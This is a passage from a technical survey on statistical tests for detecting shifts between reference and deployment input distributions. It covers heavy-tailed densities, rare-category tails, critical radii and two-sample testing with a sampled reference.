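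The formal proof averages the probability of the whole sample over all the coin tosses, then divides it by the sample's probability under the null distribution. If the mean square of this ratio under the null distribution is at most 1.81, every test at the 5% level misses some bump pattern at least half the time. The mean square is at most e raised to a constant multiple of the signal-to-noise sum, so it is close to 1 when the sum is small.

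If the null density is already as steep as the Lipschitz constant L allows, adding a bump may make it too steep. For the lower bound, Balakrishnan and Wasserman therefore assume that the null density's slope stays below L by some constant factor. Chhor and Carpentier instead allow the changed density to be slightly steeper than the null, which they note is equivalent.

### Light and heavy tails compared

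The table below applies the theorem to Balakrishnan and Wasserman's one-dimensional examples. The "spike" is a triangular density with sides of slope L, about as narrow as a Lipschitz density can be. The numerical columns set L, the scale parameters and all constants to 1, so they show only the scaling.

| Null density | Effective width T | Critical radius | Radius at n = 1,000,000 | Data needed to halve it |
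|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, width w | w | n^(−2/5) | about 0.004 | 6 times |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ν | about 5ν | n^(−2/5) | about 0.004 | 6 times |
| Spike, base 2/√L | about 1.8/√L | n^(−2/5) | about 0.004 | 6 times |
| Cauchy, scale a | grows like a·ln²(1/ε) | (n/ln² n)^(−2/5) | about 0.013 | 8 times |
| Pareto, β = 1/2 | grows like 1/ε | n^(−2/7) | about 0.019 | 11 times |
| Pareto, β = 1/4 | grows like 1/ε³ | n^(−2/11) | about 0.081 | 45 times |

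For the Cauchy density, the last two columns come from solving ε = (ln²(1/ε)/n)^(2/5). The uniform and Pareto densities are not Lipschitz because they jump at their edges, but smoothing the jumps would change only the constants.

For the spike, the radius doesn't depend on L. A larger L allows rougher changes, which are harder to detect, but it also makes the spike narrower, and the two effects cancel. For a null density of fixed width, only the first effect applies, so multiplying L by 32 doubles the radius.

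The Pareto rate follows from the truncation. Leaving out the top ε of the probability means stopping at x = ε^(−1/β), which is 10,000 for β = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, and 100 million for β = 1/4. For β below 1, T grows like ε^(−(1−β)/β) as ε falls. Solving the equation for the radius gives

$$\epsilon_n\asymp n^{-2\beta/(2+3\beta)} .$$

More data makes smaller changes detectable, but a smaller ε also brings more of the tail into the bulk, which increases the effective width. For β = 1/4, this increase cancels most of the benefit of the extra data.

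In one dimension, the slowdown begins at β = 1, where the mean of a Pareto distribution also becomes infinite. For β above 1, the effective width T is finite without truncation and equals 4β/(β − 1)² if the smallest value is 1. The usual rate n^(−2/5) applies, although T can still be large, rising from 8 at β = 2 to 440 at β = 1.1. A quantity with infinite variance but a finite mean therefore has the same rate as a Gaussian. In more than one dimension, tails lighter than these can also slow the rate.

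Spread alone can matter as much as a heavy tail. For a uniform density of width 100, the radius at a million inputs is about 0.025, larger than for the Pareto density with β = 1/2. The two radii are equal at ten million inputs, and the Pareto density is harder to test only beyond that point.

All these figures are for the worst smooth change. A test for one specified change in the bulk, such as a shift in the mean of a Gaussian, has a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, or about 0.001 at a million inputs. By this rough comparison, a test that must detect every smooth change has a radius about 4 times larger for a uniform null density and about 80 times larger for a Pareto density with β = 1/4.

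The slow Pareto rates also depend on the scale of measurement. The logarithm of a Pareto input follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail and an effective width of 4/β. If we assume that the changed density is Lipschitz on the logarithmic scale, the radius shrinks like n^(−2/5) again. The total variation distance is the same on both scales, but the Lipschitz assumption permits different changes on each. On the logarithmic scale, a change that separates values near 10,000 from values near 10,100 is as fine as one that separates 100 from 101. The assumption may well be reasonable for payment sizes, but it would be a poor one if a fault could affect a narrow range of large values.

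### Simulations and unknown smoothness

Balakrishnan and Wasserman tested their method on a standard Gaussian null density and on a Pareto density with β = 1/2. They compared the 2/3rd + tail test on adaptive bins with Pearson's test on the same bins, Pearson's test on equal-width bins, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. Its statistic is the largest difference, over all values x, between the share of inputs below x and the share expected under the null distribution.

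The test on adaptive bins could do much better than both the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the test on equal bins. Equal bins did especially badly with the Pareto density, whose effective range is very wide. Pearson's test on adaptive bins did about as well as the 2/3rd + tail test, so the bins mattered more than the statistic in these simulations.

The simulated changes were close to the worst case, since Balakrishnan and Wasserman built them from the same kind of bumps used in the lower bound. Such changes put the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a particular disadvantage because each bump adds and removes equal amounts of probability within one cell, so the expected share of inputs below any cell boundary stays the same. A shift of the whole distribution would move these shares in one direction and be much easier for that test to find. The simulations support adaptive bins as protection against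 fine, scattered changes but don't show that adaptive bins are better for every kind of shift.

A sensitive test can also detect errors in the reference density itself. A Gaussian reference is usually an approximation, and with enough inputs a test will detect the mismatch even if the input distribution has not shifted. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies tolerant tests for such imperfect references.

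Users also rarely know L, because it limits the steepness of a deployment density they haven't seen. Balakrishnan and Wasserman suggest starting with the null density's own Lipschitz constant, L₀, doubling it repeatedly, and running the test at each value with a Bonferroni correction. In one dimension, the doubling can stop at a constant multiple of n²L₀, because beyond that point the critical radius no longer shrinks with more data. For a million inputs, that takes about 40 tests.

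Trying many values of L increases the radius by a factor of at most (ln ln n)^(2/5), up to constants. This factor is about 1.5 at a million inputs. Balakrishnan and Wasserman leave open whether a better method could avoid some of this loss. The procedure lets us run the test without knowing L, but the size of the changes it can reliably detect still depends on the true value of L.

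## Why shifts inside the tail stay hidden

Valiant and Valiant's test counts inputs from the rarest categories as a single group, so a change in the mix of inputs within that group doesn't change the count. Chhor and Carpentier (2020), in *Sharp Local Minimax Rates for Goodness-of-Fit Testing*, proved that no other test can avoid this limitation, so a shift can rearrange almost the whole tail and still look like chance variation.

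### Bulk, tail and remainder

Chhor and Carpentier split the list of null probabilities, again sorted from the most common category to the rarest, after an index I. They show that the critical radius in L1 distance is

$$\epsilon_n\asymp\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=2}^{I}p_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}}\;+\;\sum_{i>I}p_i\;+\;\frac1n .$$

The first term applies the 2/3-norm to the bulk, excluding the most common category, and the last term is a lower limit that holds for every null distribution. The middle term is the null probability of the tail. If the tail holds 5% of the probability, every test can miss changes of roughly that size. More data reduces this term only by changing I so that fewer categories count as tail.

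The cut-off I is the smallest index for which

$$\sum_{i>I}p_i^2\le\frac{c}{n^2},$$

where c is a small constant that the theory does not specify exactly. A sample of n inputs contains about n²/2 pairs, and both members of a pair fall in category i with probability pᵢ². The expected number of repeats in the tail is therefore at most c/2. In other words, the tail consists of categories so improbable that none of them should appear twice.

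The number of rare categories matters as much as their total probability. Suppose the rare categories are equally likely and together hold 5% of the probability, and n is 100,000. If there are 5,000 of them, each should appear once on average and the sample should contain about 2,500 repeated pairs, so these categories belong to the bulk. If there are a billion, the expected number of repeated pairs is about 0.01, so the categories all belong to the tail.

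Valiant and Valiant's cut-off depends on ε, the size of the change to look for, so finding the critical radius means solving an equation. The new cut-off depends only on the null distribution and n. Both give the same radius up to a constant factor. Balakrishnan and Wasserman believed that the lower and upper bounds, with tail cut-offs at ε and ε/16, could give very different radii for unusual distributions, but Chhor and Carpentier show that for categories the two radii are always within a factor of 16. V, the 2/3-norm of the bulk, never increases when the cut-off rises. If the lower bound's radius were less than a sixteenth of the upper bound's, its cut-off would be the lower of the two, so its V would be at least as large, and so would its radius, which is a contradiction. For a fixed ε, however, the two bounds can require very different numbers of inputs.

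### Two tests for the tail

For the bulk, Chhor and Carpentier use a close relative of Valiant and Valiant's statistic. They split the sample in half and, in each half, subtract each category's null probability pᵢ from its observed share. For each category, they multiply the two differences and divide by pᵢ^(2/3), then add up the results. Because the halves are independent, the products average to zero when nothing has changed, so the statistic needs no correction term.

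The tail gets two tests of its own:

- The *count test* adds up all inputs in the tail and raises an alarm if the total is too far from its expected value, in either direction.
- The *repeat test* raises an alarm if any tail category appears twice.

The repeat test needs no threshold, because the tail is defined so that a repeat is unlikely under the null. For the count test, the proof sets the threshold at 4/√η standard deviations, where η is the largest acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities. With η at 10%, that is almost 13 standard deviations. Like the guaranteed thresholds of the earlier tests, this one is very conservative. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, so a user who knows the null distribution of the count can calculate a much lower threshold.

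The count test alone achieves the optimal rate for the tail in L1 distance. If the tail has probability τ under the null, a change of size 3τ inside it at least doubles the tail's total probability, as in Valiant and Valiant's example. Only changes of size 2τ or less can leave that total unchanged.

### A billion rare categories

Suppose the tail consists of a billion rare categories that share 5% of the probability equally, and a few common categories hold the rest. The rare categories could be the exact wordings of search queries that almost nobody types twice. A sample of 100,000 deployment inputs would contain, on average, 5,000 inputs from the tail, with a standard deviation of 69, and only 0.0125 repeats among them.

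Suppose we pair the rare categories at random and toss a coin for each pair to decide which category gets the probability of both. Half of the rare categories then disappear and the other half double in probability, which is a change of ε = 0.05. Ignoring constants, the critical radius for this reference is about 0.04 by Valiant and Valiant's equation and 0.05 by the tail term.

The expected count in the tail is still 5,000, but the expected number of repeats rises from 0.0125 to 0.025. The repeat test gives a false alarm 1.2% of the time if nothing has changed and detects the change 2.5% of the time.

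No test can do much better with this sample. As with the comb of halves, the sample carries information about the coins only if two inputs land in the same pair of categories. The expected number of such coincidences is only 0.025, and even under the null the two inputs would fall in the same category half the time. Averaged over the coin tosses, the power of any test exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most 1.25 percentage points, and the repeat test achieves almost all of this.

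A rise in the tail's total is far easier to detect. If half a percent of all inputs moved from the common categories into the tail, ε would be only 0.01, but the expected tail count would rise from 5,000 to 5,500, an increase of more than seven standard deviations. The count test would detect this change almost every time, although the change is a fifth the size of the rearrangement the test misses.

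More data eventually reveals the rearrangement, because the expected number of repeats grows with the square of n. With millions of inputs, some repeats occur even under the null, so the test has to count them and compare the total with a threshold. The table uses the Poisson distribution and the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%:

| Deployment inputs | Expected repeats, no change | Expected repeats after the change | Alarm threshold | Probability of an alarm |
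|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 11% |
| 2 million | 5 | 10 | 12 | 30% |
| 3 million | 11.25 | 22.5 | 21 | 65% |
| 4 million | 20 | 40 | 32 | 91% |

Other tests cannot reduce these numbers by much when the surviving half is random. Each repeat doubles the ratio of the sample's probability under the change to its probability under the null, and hardly anything else in the sample affects this ratio. The best test uses this ratio, so it amounts to counting repeats.

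If we knew which categories survived, the shift would be easy to detect, because their expected combined count in 100,000 inputs rises from 2,500 to 5,000. If a system fails on exactly those categories, its failure rate doubles from 2.5% to 5%. But when the categories are unknown, a test that uses only the inputs has almost no chance of detecting the change.

By the time the test works, the rare categories no longer form a tail in the technical sense, since some of them should appear twice. Chhor and Carpentier point out that for any fixed list of categories, the bulk eventually covers the whole list as n grows. For K equally likely categories with total probability τ, this takes on the order of √K/τ inputs, which is about 630,000 in the example.

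### Emptying most categories and raising a few

Doubling half of the categories is a mild rearrangement. For the general lower bound, Chhor and Carpentier concentrate the tail much more, as far as they can without producing repeats. They choose a common level

$$\bar p=\frac{c'}{n^2\,\tau},$$

where c′ is another small constant and τ is again the tail's null probability. Each tail category is then raised to p̄ with probability pᵢ/p̄ and emptied otherwise, independently of the others. The most probable tail categories may already be too close to p̄ for this, and the construction leaves them unchanged.

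Neither tail test responds to this change. The average new probability of category i is still pᵢ, so its expected count stays the same. The expected number of repeats is about n²p̄τ/2 = c′/2, which is small. If no category appears twice, the tail part of the sample is a set of different categories, each of which had almost the same chance of appearing as under the null. Yet the separation is at least about τ, and it approaches 2τ when p̄ is far above the original probabilities. The critical radius must therefore include the tail term.

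The rows below use the billion-category example to show how concentrated the tail can become before repeats reveal the shift. In each row, the whole 5% is spread evenly over a random subset of the tail, and n is 100,000. The test raises an alarm at the first repeat, and its false-alarm rate is again 1.2%.

| Tail categories that remain | Separation ε | Expected repeats | Probability of an alarm |
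|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 0.09 | 0.125 | 12% |
| 10 million | 0.099 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 4 million | almost 0.1 | 3.1 | 96% |

The repeat test is reliable only when tail inputs are concentrated in less than half a percent of the tail's categories. It is still worth running because it takes little effort and the count test would miss even a shift this extreme. For example, the repeat test would immediately detect a fault or an attacker sending the same few thousand unusual queries over and over.

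A different measure of distance can make the problem seem to disappear. Chhor and Carpentier also study distances computed by summing |qᵢ − pᵢ|ᵗ over the categories and taking the t-th root, where qᵢ is the deployment probability and t is between 1 and 2. At t = 2, the critical radius has no tail term, and one unweighted statistic covers all categories. For t strictly between 1 and 2, the tail needs both the count test and the repeat test. But the problem seems to disappear at t = 2 only because rearrangements within the tail are tiny in L2. Doubling the probabilities of a random half of the billion categories is a shift of 0.05 in L1 and only 0.0000016 in L2, although it affects the same inputs. Two densities can be arbitrarily close in L2 and still be trivial to tell apart, and in their later work on densities, Chhor and Carpentier concede that distances with t above 1 have no clear practical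 meaning.

### The same limit for densities

For densities, Chhor and Carpentier draw the boundary at a level of the null density p₀. The bulk is the region where p₀ is above the level, and the tail is the region where it is below. For Lipschitz densities in D dimensions, the critical radius in L1 distance is

$$\epsilon_n\asymp\left(\frac{L^{D/2}}{n}\Big(\int_{\text{bulk}}p_0^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/\gamma}\right)^{2/(4+D)}+\;P_0(\text{tail})\;+\;\frac1n,\qquad \gamma=\frac{2}{3+D}.$$

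The bulk term has the same form as Balakrishnan and Wasserman's result. The cut-off is now an explicit function of p₀, L and n, although the proof uses slightly different levels for the bulk and tail terms.

On a continuous space, whether two inputs count as a repeat depends on the size of the cells. Chhor and Carpentier divide the tail into cells of equal width,

$$h=\big(n^2\,L\,P_0(\text{tail})\big)^{-1/(1+D)},$$

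and set the density level low enough that none of these cells should receive two inputs under the null. The formula for h follows from the smoothness assumption. A bump that fits into a cell of width h can be at most about Lh high, so it holds a probability of about Lh^(1+D). With this choice of h, that probability is 1/(n²P₀(tail)), the same level as p̄ for categories, up to a constant. The cells are just wide enough for a smooth bump to hold as much probability as it can without causing repeats.

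The count test and the repeat test then work as before, with cells in place of categories. The lower bound needs more care, because a smooth density cannot drop to zero abruptly at the edge of a cell. The construction removes only a small fraction of the density in most cells, and in a few randomly chosen cells it adds a bump that is large compared with the null density there. The gains balance the losses on average, and rescaling makes the total probability exactly 1. Balakrishnan and Wasserman had not given a separate lower bound for the tail.

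### How much of a density is tail

The tail term hardly matters when the null is light-tailed. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the tail's probability shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, it is about 0.0001 at a million inputs, while the critical radius is about 0.004. On a bounded region with L fixed, the bulk also dominates once n is large enough, whatever the shape of the null density.

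For a Pareto null with β below 1, the tail term does not become negligible as n grows, and in the Lipschitz case it reproduces the rate n^(−2β/(2+3β)). With β = 1/2, a million inputs, and L and all constants equal to 1, the tail begins at a value of about 2,700 and holds about 2% of the probability.

The sample should contain about 19,000 inputs from this tail, which is plenty for detecting a broad change. If many of the values near 3,000 moved to around 10,000, a few wide bins would show it. The changes that stay hidden are much finer, since the formula for h gives tail cells about seven millionths of a unit wide, at values in the thousands. A Lipschitz constant of 1 allows such fine changes because the null density in this region is only a few millionths, so the density can fall to zero and recover within a few millionths of a unit. A shift of this kind is implausible for most measured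 quantities. The tail term limits what a test can guarantee under a weak assumption, but it gives little information about how often real shifts in a heavy tail go unnoticed.

Rare categories are more of a concern than rare numerical values because two different categories may have nothing in common. A system may handle one search query correctly and fail on another, whereas two numbers a millionth of a unit apart are practically the same input.

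Some densities are so spread out that they consist entirely of tail. In one dimension, this happens when the null density never exceeds a small constant times √L/n. A nearly uniform density with smooth edges meets this condition if it is wide enough. With L = 1 and a million inputs, the width must be some constant multiple of a million units. The critical radius is then of order 1, out of a maximum of 2, so a smooth change can affect a large share of all inputs and remain undetectable.

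More data would shrink the critical radius for that density, but for every n there is a wider density with the same problem. The global minimax rate over all smooth densities on an unbounded space therefore does not improve with n. Chhor and Carpentier take this as a reason to study each null distribution separately, since a worst-case result would suggest that testing is hopeless even for a Gaussian. They note that researchers had already found the same behaviour in density estimation, where no method's worst-case L1 error shrinks with n on an unbounded space.

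### Densities smoother than Lipschitz

Chhor and Carpentier extend their theorem to densities with a Hölder exponent s above 1, under the extra condition mentioned earlier. For any two points x and y, the null density and the changed density must both satisfy

$$|p(x)-p(y)|\le c_\star\,p(x)+L\,\|x-y\|^{s},$$

where c⋆ is a constant below 1/2. (The changed density may have slightly larger constants.) For s up to 1, every Hölder density meets this condition automatically. For larger s, it excludes densities that rise too quickly from values near zero.

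A smooth density can fail the condition. For example, a density with two humps might touch zero at one point x between them and rise on either side like a parabola. If s = 3, the condition requires the density at a small distance d from x to be at most Ld³. The parabola is proportional to d², which is larger than Ld³ when d is small enough, so the condition fails. The density would have to be flatter around x to satisfy it.

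Chhor and Carpentier do not consider this condition very restrictive, and they note that every density with a single peak satisfies it. The condition is harder to check for the deployment density, which nobody knows in advance. When s = 3, for example, the theorem does not cover a fault that removes the inputs around one value and leaves a parabola-shaped gap in a single-peaked distribution.

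## When the reference is itself only a sample

The limits so far assume that we know the null distribution exactly. Most users have only m reference inputs, which give little information about how common a rare category was before deployment. Suppose a category appears once in deployment and never in the reference. It may be new, or the reference may have missed it by chance. If the two samples are the same size and nothing has changed, a category that appears once in the combined data is equally likely to be in either sample. The single observation is therefore no evidence of a shift.

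Categories that appear once in deployment and never in the reference can make up most of the data. With a million equally likely categories and 100,000 inputs in each sample, there should be about 82,000 such categories even if nothing has changed. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (Bhattacharya and Valiant, 2015) cites two genetic studies of more than 14,000 people each, in which over 80% of the observed mutations appeared only once.

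Comparing the observed shares directly is therefore misleading. In the example with a million categories, the L1 distance between the observed shares would be about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2, even if the distribution had not changed. Bhattacharya and Valiant found the same problem in real text. They compared samples of the words that follow a given word in Google's collection of books, with 1,000 examples in one sample and 50 to 1,000 in the other. The distance between the observed shares did not reliably distinguish a pair of samples for "wolf" from a pair with one sample for "wolf" and one for "fox", but a statistic that corrects for chance differences did.

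### The rare region with a sampled reference

In the earlier example of a rare region, we knew the reference probability was exactly 1 in 10,000, and a test on 100,000 deployment inputs detected a doubling 62% of the time. Suppose we instead have to estimate that probability from 100,000 reference inputs. We expect only 10 of them to come from the region, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the estimate is poor.

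The standard test adds up the region's inputs in both samples and checks how many of them come from deployment. If nothing has changed, each is equally likely to come from either sample, so the deployment count follows a binomial distribution. At the 1% level, a total of 30 justifies an alarm if at least 22 come from deployment. If the reference contains no inputs from the region, an alarm takes seven deployment inputs. The table gives the power of this test when the rate doubles:

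| Reference inputs | Deployment inputs | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 56% |
| Rate known exactly | 100,000 | 62% |
| 100,000 | Unlimited | 46% |

A reference ten times the size of the deployment sample recovers most of the lost power. With that reference, two rare inputs in the deployment sample are enough to raise an alarm if the reference contains none. The last row shows that waiting for more deployment data doesn't solve the problem. Unlimited deployment data would give the new rate exactly, but the estimate of the old rate would still be based on about 10 rare inputs.

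If we skip this correction and use the observed reference count as if it were the true expected count, the test gives too many false alarms. When the two samples are the same size, a test meant to give false alarms at most 1% of the time gives them about 6% of the time.

### The cost over all categories

For an omnibus test with n inputs in each sample, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found the global rate. The critical radius for the hardest pair of distributions on K categories is

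$$\epsilon_n\asymp\max\Big\{\frac{K^{1/2}}{n^{3/4}},\ \frac{K^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}\Big\},$$

compared with K^(1/4)/√n when the null is known. For K = 1,000,000 and n = 100,000, the scaling gives about 0.18 instead of 0.10. With only 10,000 inputs it gives 1.0 instead of 0.32. The first term is larger only when there are fewer inputs than categories, so the two problems have the same rate once n reaches K.

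The loss comes from categories that are common enough to produce repeats but too rare to show up reliably in the reference. Suppose 50,000 fairly common categories share half of the probability, ten million rare ones share the other half, and each sample has 100,000 inputs. Each fairly common category appears once per sample on average. Now suppose half of the rare categories disappear and the others double in probability.

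With a known reference, we can set the fairly common categories aside and count repeats among the rare ones. The shift raises the expected number from 125 to 250, an increase of about 11 standard deviations. With a sampled reference, we could count repeats in the categories that the reference missed, but these include 37% of the fairly common categories, which produce about 9,200 repeats in deployment, give or take 175. The shift adds about 125 repeats, less than one standard deviation.

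Diakonikolas and Kane (2016) show in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* that mixtures like this one are the worst case. The paper's test needs the most data when the more common categories each have a probability of about K^(−2/3)ε^(4/3). At the critical radius, this probability is about 1/n, so each of these categories should appear about once. For a nearly uniform distribution, which is the hardest null when the reference is known, the test needs about √K/ε² inputs up to logarithmic factors, so not knowing the reference adds little to the number of inputs needed.

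Smaller error probabilities are fairly cheap. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, found the exact scaling for an error probability δ:

$$n\asymp\frac{K^{2/3}\log^{1/3}(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{4/3}}+\frac{\sqrt{K\log(1/\delta)}+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For large K, reducing δ from 1/3 to 1% multiplies the data needed by 1.6 to 2.1, whereas taking a majority vote over batches multiplies it by 83. The test splits each sample into two batches. For each category, it adds the differences in count between deployment and reference batches and subtracts the differences between batches of the same sample. The result averages zero when the distribution has not changed, and a category that appears only once in all four batches contributes zero.

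### What "local" means when neither distribution is known

The definition of the local rate for a known null can't be used directly here, because a test designed for one particular null distribution could use that distribution's probabilities. Lam-Weil, Carpentier and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *Local minimax rates for closeness testing of discrete distributions*, therefore fix only the approximate shape of the reference.

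They sort a list of probabilities into levels, each covering a factor of two. The reference may be any distribution with a similar number of categories at each level. Specifically, for each level, the number of reference categories in that level and the two adjacent ones must be at least half the list's count in that level, and at most one and a half times the list's count within two levels of it. Any category may have any place in the list, so knowing the list doesn't reveal which categories are common.

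Let p₁ to p_K be the list in descending order, and let J be the position of the first category with an expected count of at most one, so that p_J ≤ 1/n. For two samples of size n, the critical radius is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\epsilon_n\approx\max\Big\{\frac{\big(\sum_{i\le J}p_i^{2/3}\big)^{3/4}}{\sqrt n},\ \min_{I\ge J}\max\Big[\frac{\sqrt I}{n}\max\{1,R\}^{1/4},\ \sum_{i\ge I}p_i\Big],\ \frac1{\sqrt n}\Big\},$$

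$$R=n^2\sum_{i=1}^K p_i^2\,e^{-u\,n\,p_i}.$$

The first term covers common categories and is the same 2/3-norm as when the null distribution is known. These categories appear often enough in the reference sample for a test to estimate suitable weights.

The term with R covers the intermediate categories, from J to I. Since e^(−np) is the probability that n draws miss a category of probability p, R is roughly twice the expected number of deployment repeats in categories that the reference missed. Such repeats hid the change in the earlier example. The constant u is 1/2 in the upper bound and 2.001 in the lower bound.

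The sum over i ≥ I is the tail's total probability, as in Chhor and Carpentier's result for a known null. Taking the minimum over I puts the boundary between the intermediate categories and the tail where the radius is smallest. The last term, 1/√n, is roughly the sampling error in the observed share of a common category.

The gap from the known-null problem lies entirely in categories that should appear less than about once but are not rare enough to count as tail under a known null. The table applies both formulas to references of different shapes, with 100,000 inputs in each sample and all constants and logarithmic factors omitted:

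| Reference distribution | Radius, known null | Radius, sampled reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal categories | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 million equal categories | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50 categories share one half, 10 million the other | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 categories share one half, 10 million the other | 0.12 | 0.22 to 0.28 |

The gap appears in the last row because the reference misses many of the 50,000 fairly common categories. A reference whose probabilities fall off gradually will usually have some categories like these. Rare categories alone don't create a gap, and neither does mixing them with very common ones. In the third row, each of the 50 common categories appears about 1,000 times in the reference, so a test can easily separate them from the rest.

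The lower bound was the main new result. Diakonikolas and Kane already had a test whose data requirement adapts to the unknown distribution. It sorts categories by how often they appear in a first sample of about a inputs, then runs a separate test on each group. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

$$n\approx\min_{a>0}\Big\{a+\frac{K_a\,S_a}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\big(\sum_i p_i^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}$$

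inputs from each distribution. Here K_a is the number of categories with probability below 1/a, and S_a is the square root of the sum of their squared probabilities. A larger first sample costs more but leaves fewer categories in the group of rare ones.

Diakonikolas and Kane's bound can be far too pessimistic when there are very many rare categories. In an example from Lam-Weil and colleagues, two common categories hold most of the probability and n⁴ rare ones share a small remainder h. The true radius is about h + 1/√n, but the bound is too large to guarantee anything. It has no separate term for the tail, so it is computed as if a test had to examine the rare categories one by one.

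### A test in four parts

Lam-Weil and colleagues' test achieves this rate without knowing the shape of the reference. It splits both samples into three parts and raises an alarm if any of four checks does:

- The first check compares each category's share in the two samples and looks for a single large difference.
- The second is a version of the 2/3 test. It weights each category by its estimated reference probability to the power −2/3, and it counts a category that does not appear as if it had appeared once.
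- The third looks only at categories missing from one part of the reference. It multiplies the differences in count from the two remaining parts of the data and adds up the products without weights.
- The fourth adds up all inputs from these missing categories and raises an alarm if deployment has too many more of them than the remaining reference data.

The fourth check accounts for categories that may seem new only because the reference is a sample. It uses one part of the reference to define which categories count as unseen, and another part to estimate how many inputs from unseen categories to expect by chance. A single new category means little, but finding many more such inputs than estimated is evidence of a shift.

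The theory does not give usable alarm thresholds, and we can't simulate the null distribution if we don't know it. We can instead use a *permutation test*, which pools the two samples, divides the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the statistic. After many repetitions, we set the threshold at the value that the statistic exceeds in only a fraction α of the random divisions. This keeps the false-alarm rate at α because every division is equally likely when both samples come from the same distribution.

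### How far a larger reference helps

Users can often collect a large reference but want to detect a shift from few deployment inputs. A larger reference helps in Diakonikolas and Kane's method, which uses part of it to split common categories. A category that appears *a* times in that part becomes *a* + 1 subcategories, and each later input from the category is assigned to one of them at random. Splitting leaves the L1 separation unchanged but reduces the number of repeats from common categories.

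If the splitting uses m inputs, the sum of the squared probabilities afterwards is at most 1/m on average. An unweighted test on the new categories needs a number of inputs proportional to K/ε² times the square root of this sum. When the reference is the larger sample, the number of deployment inputs required is therefore

$$n\asymp\max\Big\{\frac{K}{\sqrt m\,\epsilon^2},\ \frac{\sqrt K}{\epsilon^2}\Big\}.$$

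The second term is the sample size needed when the null is known, and it dominates once m reaches K. After that, a larger reference can reduce the required sample size only by a constant factor. The formula applies when m is at least about the larger of K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √K/ε².

With a million categories and 100,000 deployment inputs, the critical radius falls from about 0.18 with 100,000 reference inputs to 0.10 with a million, and stays there with ten million. If we keep ε at 0.18, increasing the reference from 100,000 to a million inputs reduces the number of deployment inputs required from 100,000 to about 32,000. Making the reference 100 times as large reduces the number required by 90%, provided that m stays below K.

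The formula also applies when the two samples are swapped. A reference of 100,000 inputs and a deployment sample of a million give the same radius of 0.10. Collecting more deployment data does not reduce it further, because the size of the reference sets the limit.

Bhattacharya and Valiant had proved the same trade-off a year earlier, but only for ε above K^(−1/12). With a million categories, their proof covers only changes larger than 0.32. Diakonikolas and Kane removed the restriction, and Diakonikolas and colleagues later extended the trade-off to any error probability.

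Bhattacharya and Valiant's test is closer to Pearson's. If a category appears Rᵢ times in the reference and Xᵢ times in deployment, its main statistic is

$$Z=\sum_i\frac{(nR_i-mX_i)^2-(n^2R_i+m^2X_i)}{R_i+X_i}.$$

A category that appears only once in the combined data adds zero to the statistic, but one that appears twice in deployment and never in the reference adds m², which can be very large. This is a problem when the reference has about K inputs and deployment has only about √K, because a few such categories are then likely to appear by chance. If the reference distribution is uniform over a million categories and the reference sample has a million inputs, 37% of the repeats in deployment fall in categories missing from that sample.

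Bhattacharya and Valiant solve this by adding a statistic that counts the categories with exactly two deployment inputs, weighting each by 1/(Rᵢ + 1). A repeat still counts most when the reference contains no inputs from that category, but its weight is now at most one. The test also raises an alarm if a category appears three or more times in deployment but too rarely in the reference. In their experiments, they used only the main statistic and skipped the sample splitting that their proofs require. They advise practitioners not to give up half of their data to splitting.

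### Smooth densities

For smooth densities on a bounded region, the global rate is the same whether the reference is known or only sampled. *Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the radius for ordinary two-sample testing as n^(−2s/(4s+D)) in L2 distance, with the same exponent as for a known uniform density. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses the same benchmark for densities whose difference is smooth.

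A mixture of rare and fairly common categories makes the two-sample problem harder. A smooth density on a bounded region cannot produce this mixture among small bins. Its height is limited, so no small bin can be much more probable than the average bin.

*Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) studies tests that add noise to protect the people in the data. Up to a constant factor, the smallest L1 distance these tests can reliably detect depends only on the smaller of the two sample sizes. Enlarging the reference beyond the size of the other sample therefore improves detection by at most a constant factor.

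There seems to be no local two-sample rate for densities, including heavy-tailed ones. Lam-Weil and colleagues call the extension to densities a major open direction. The known-null results still give a lower limit on the radius, since two-sample testing cannot be easier. For the Pareto density with β = 1/4, this limit is about 0.08 at a million inputs, ignoring constants. The true radius may well be larger, because a heavy-tailed density spread over many bins can produce the same mixture of rare and fairly common bins.

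### False alarms from treating the reference as exact

Ignoring the reference's sampling error can cause many false alarms even when there are only a few categories and all of them are common. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calculates the effect for the population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure of change in category shares. When nothing has changed and both samples are large,

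$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\mathrm{PSI}$$

approximately follows a χ² distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. A user who treats the reference as exact multiplies the PSI by n instead. If the samples are equally large, this doubles the statistic. With five categories, the false-alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to about 31%.

The same approximation gives about 72% for 20 categories. With five categories and a reference ten times as large as the deployment sample, the rate is about 7%. If the reference is a hundred times as large, the rate is 5.2%.

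## Tests aimed at rare inputs

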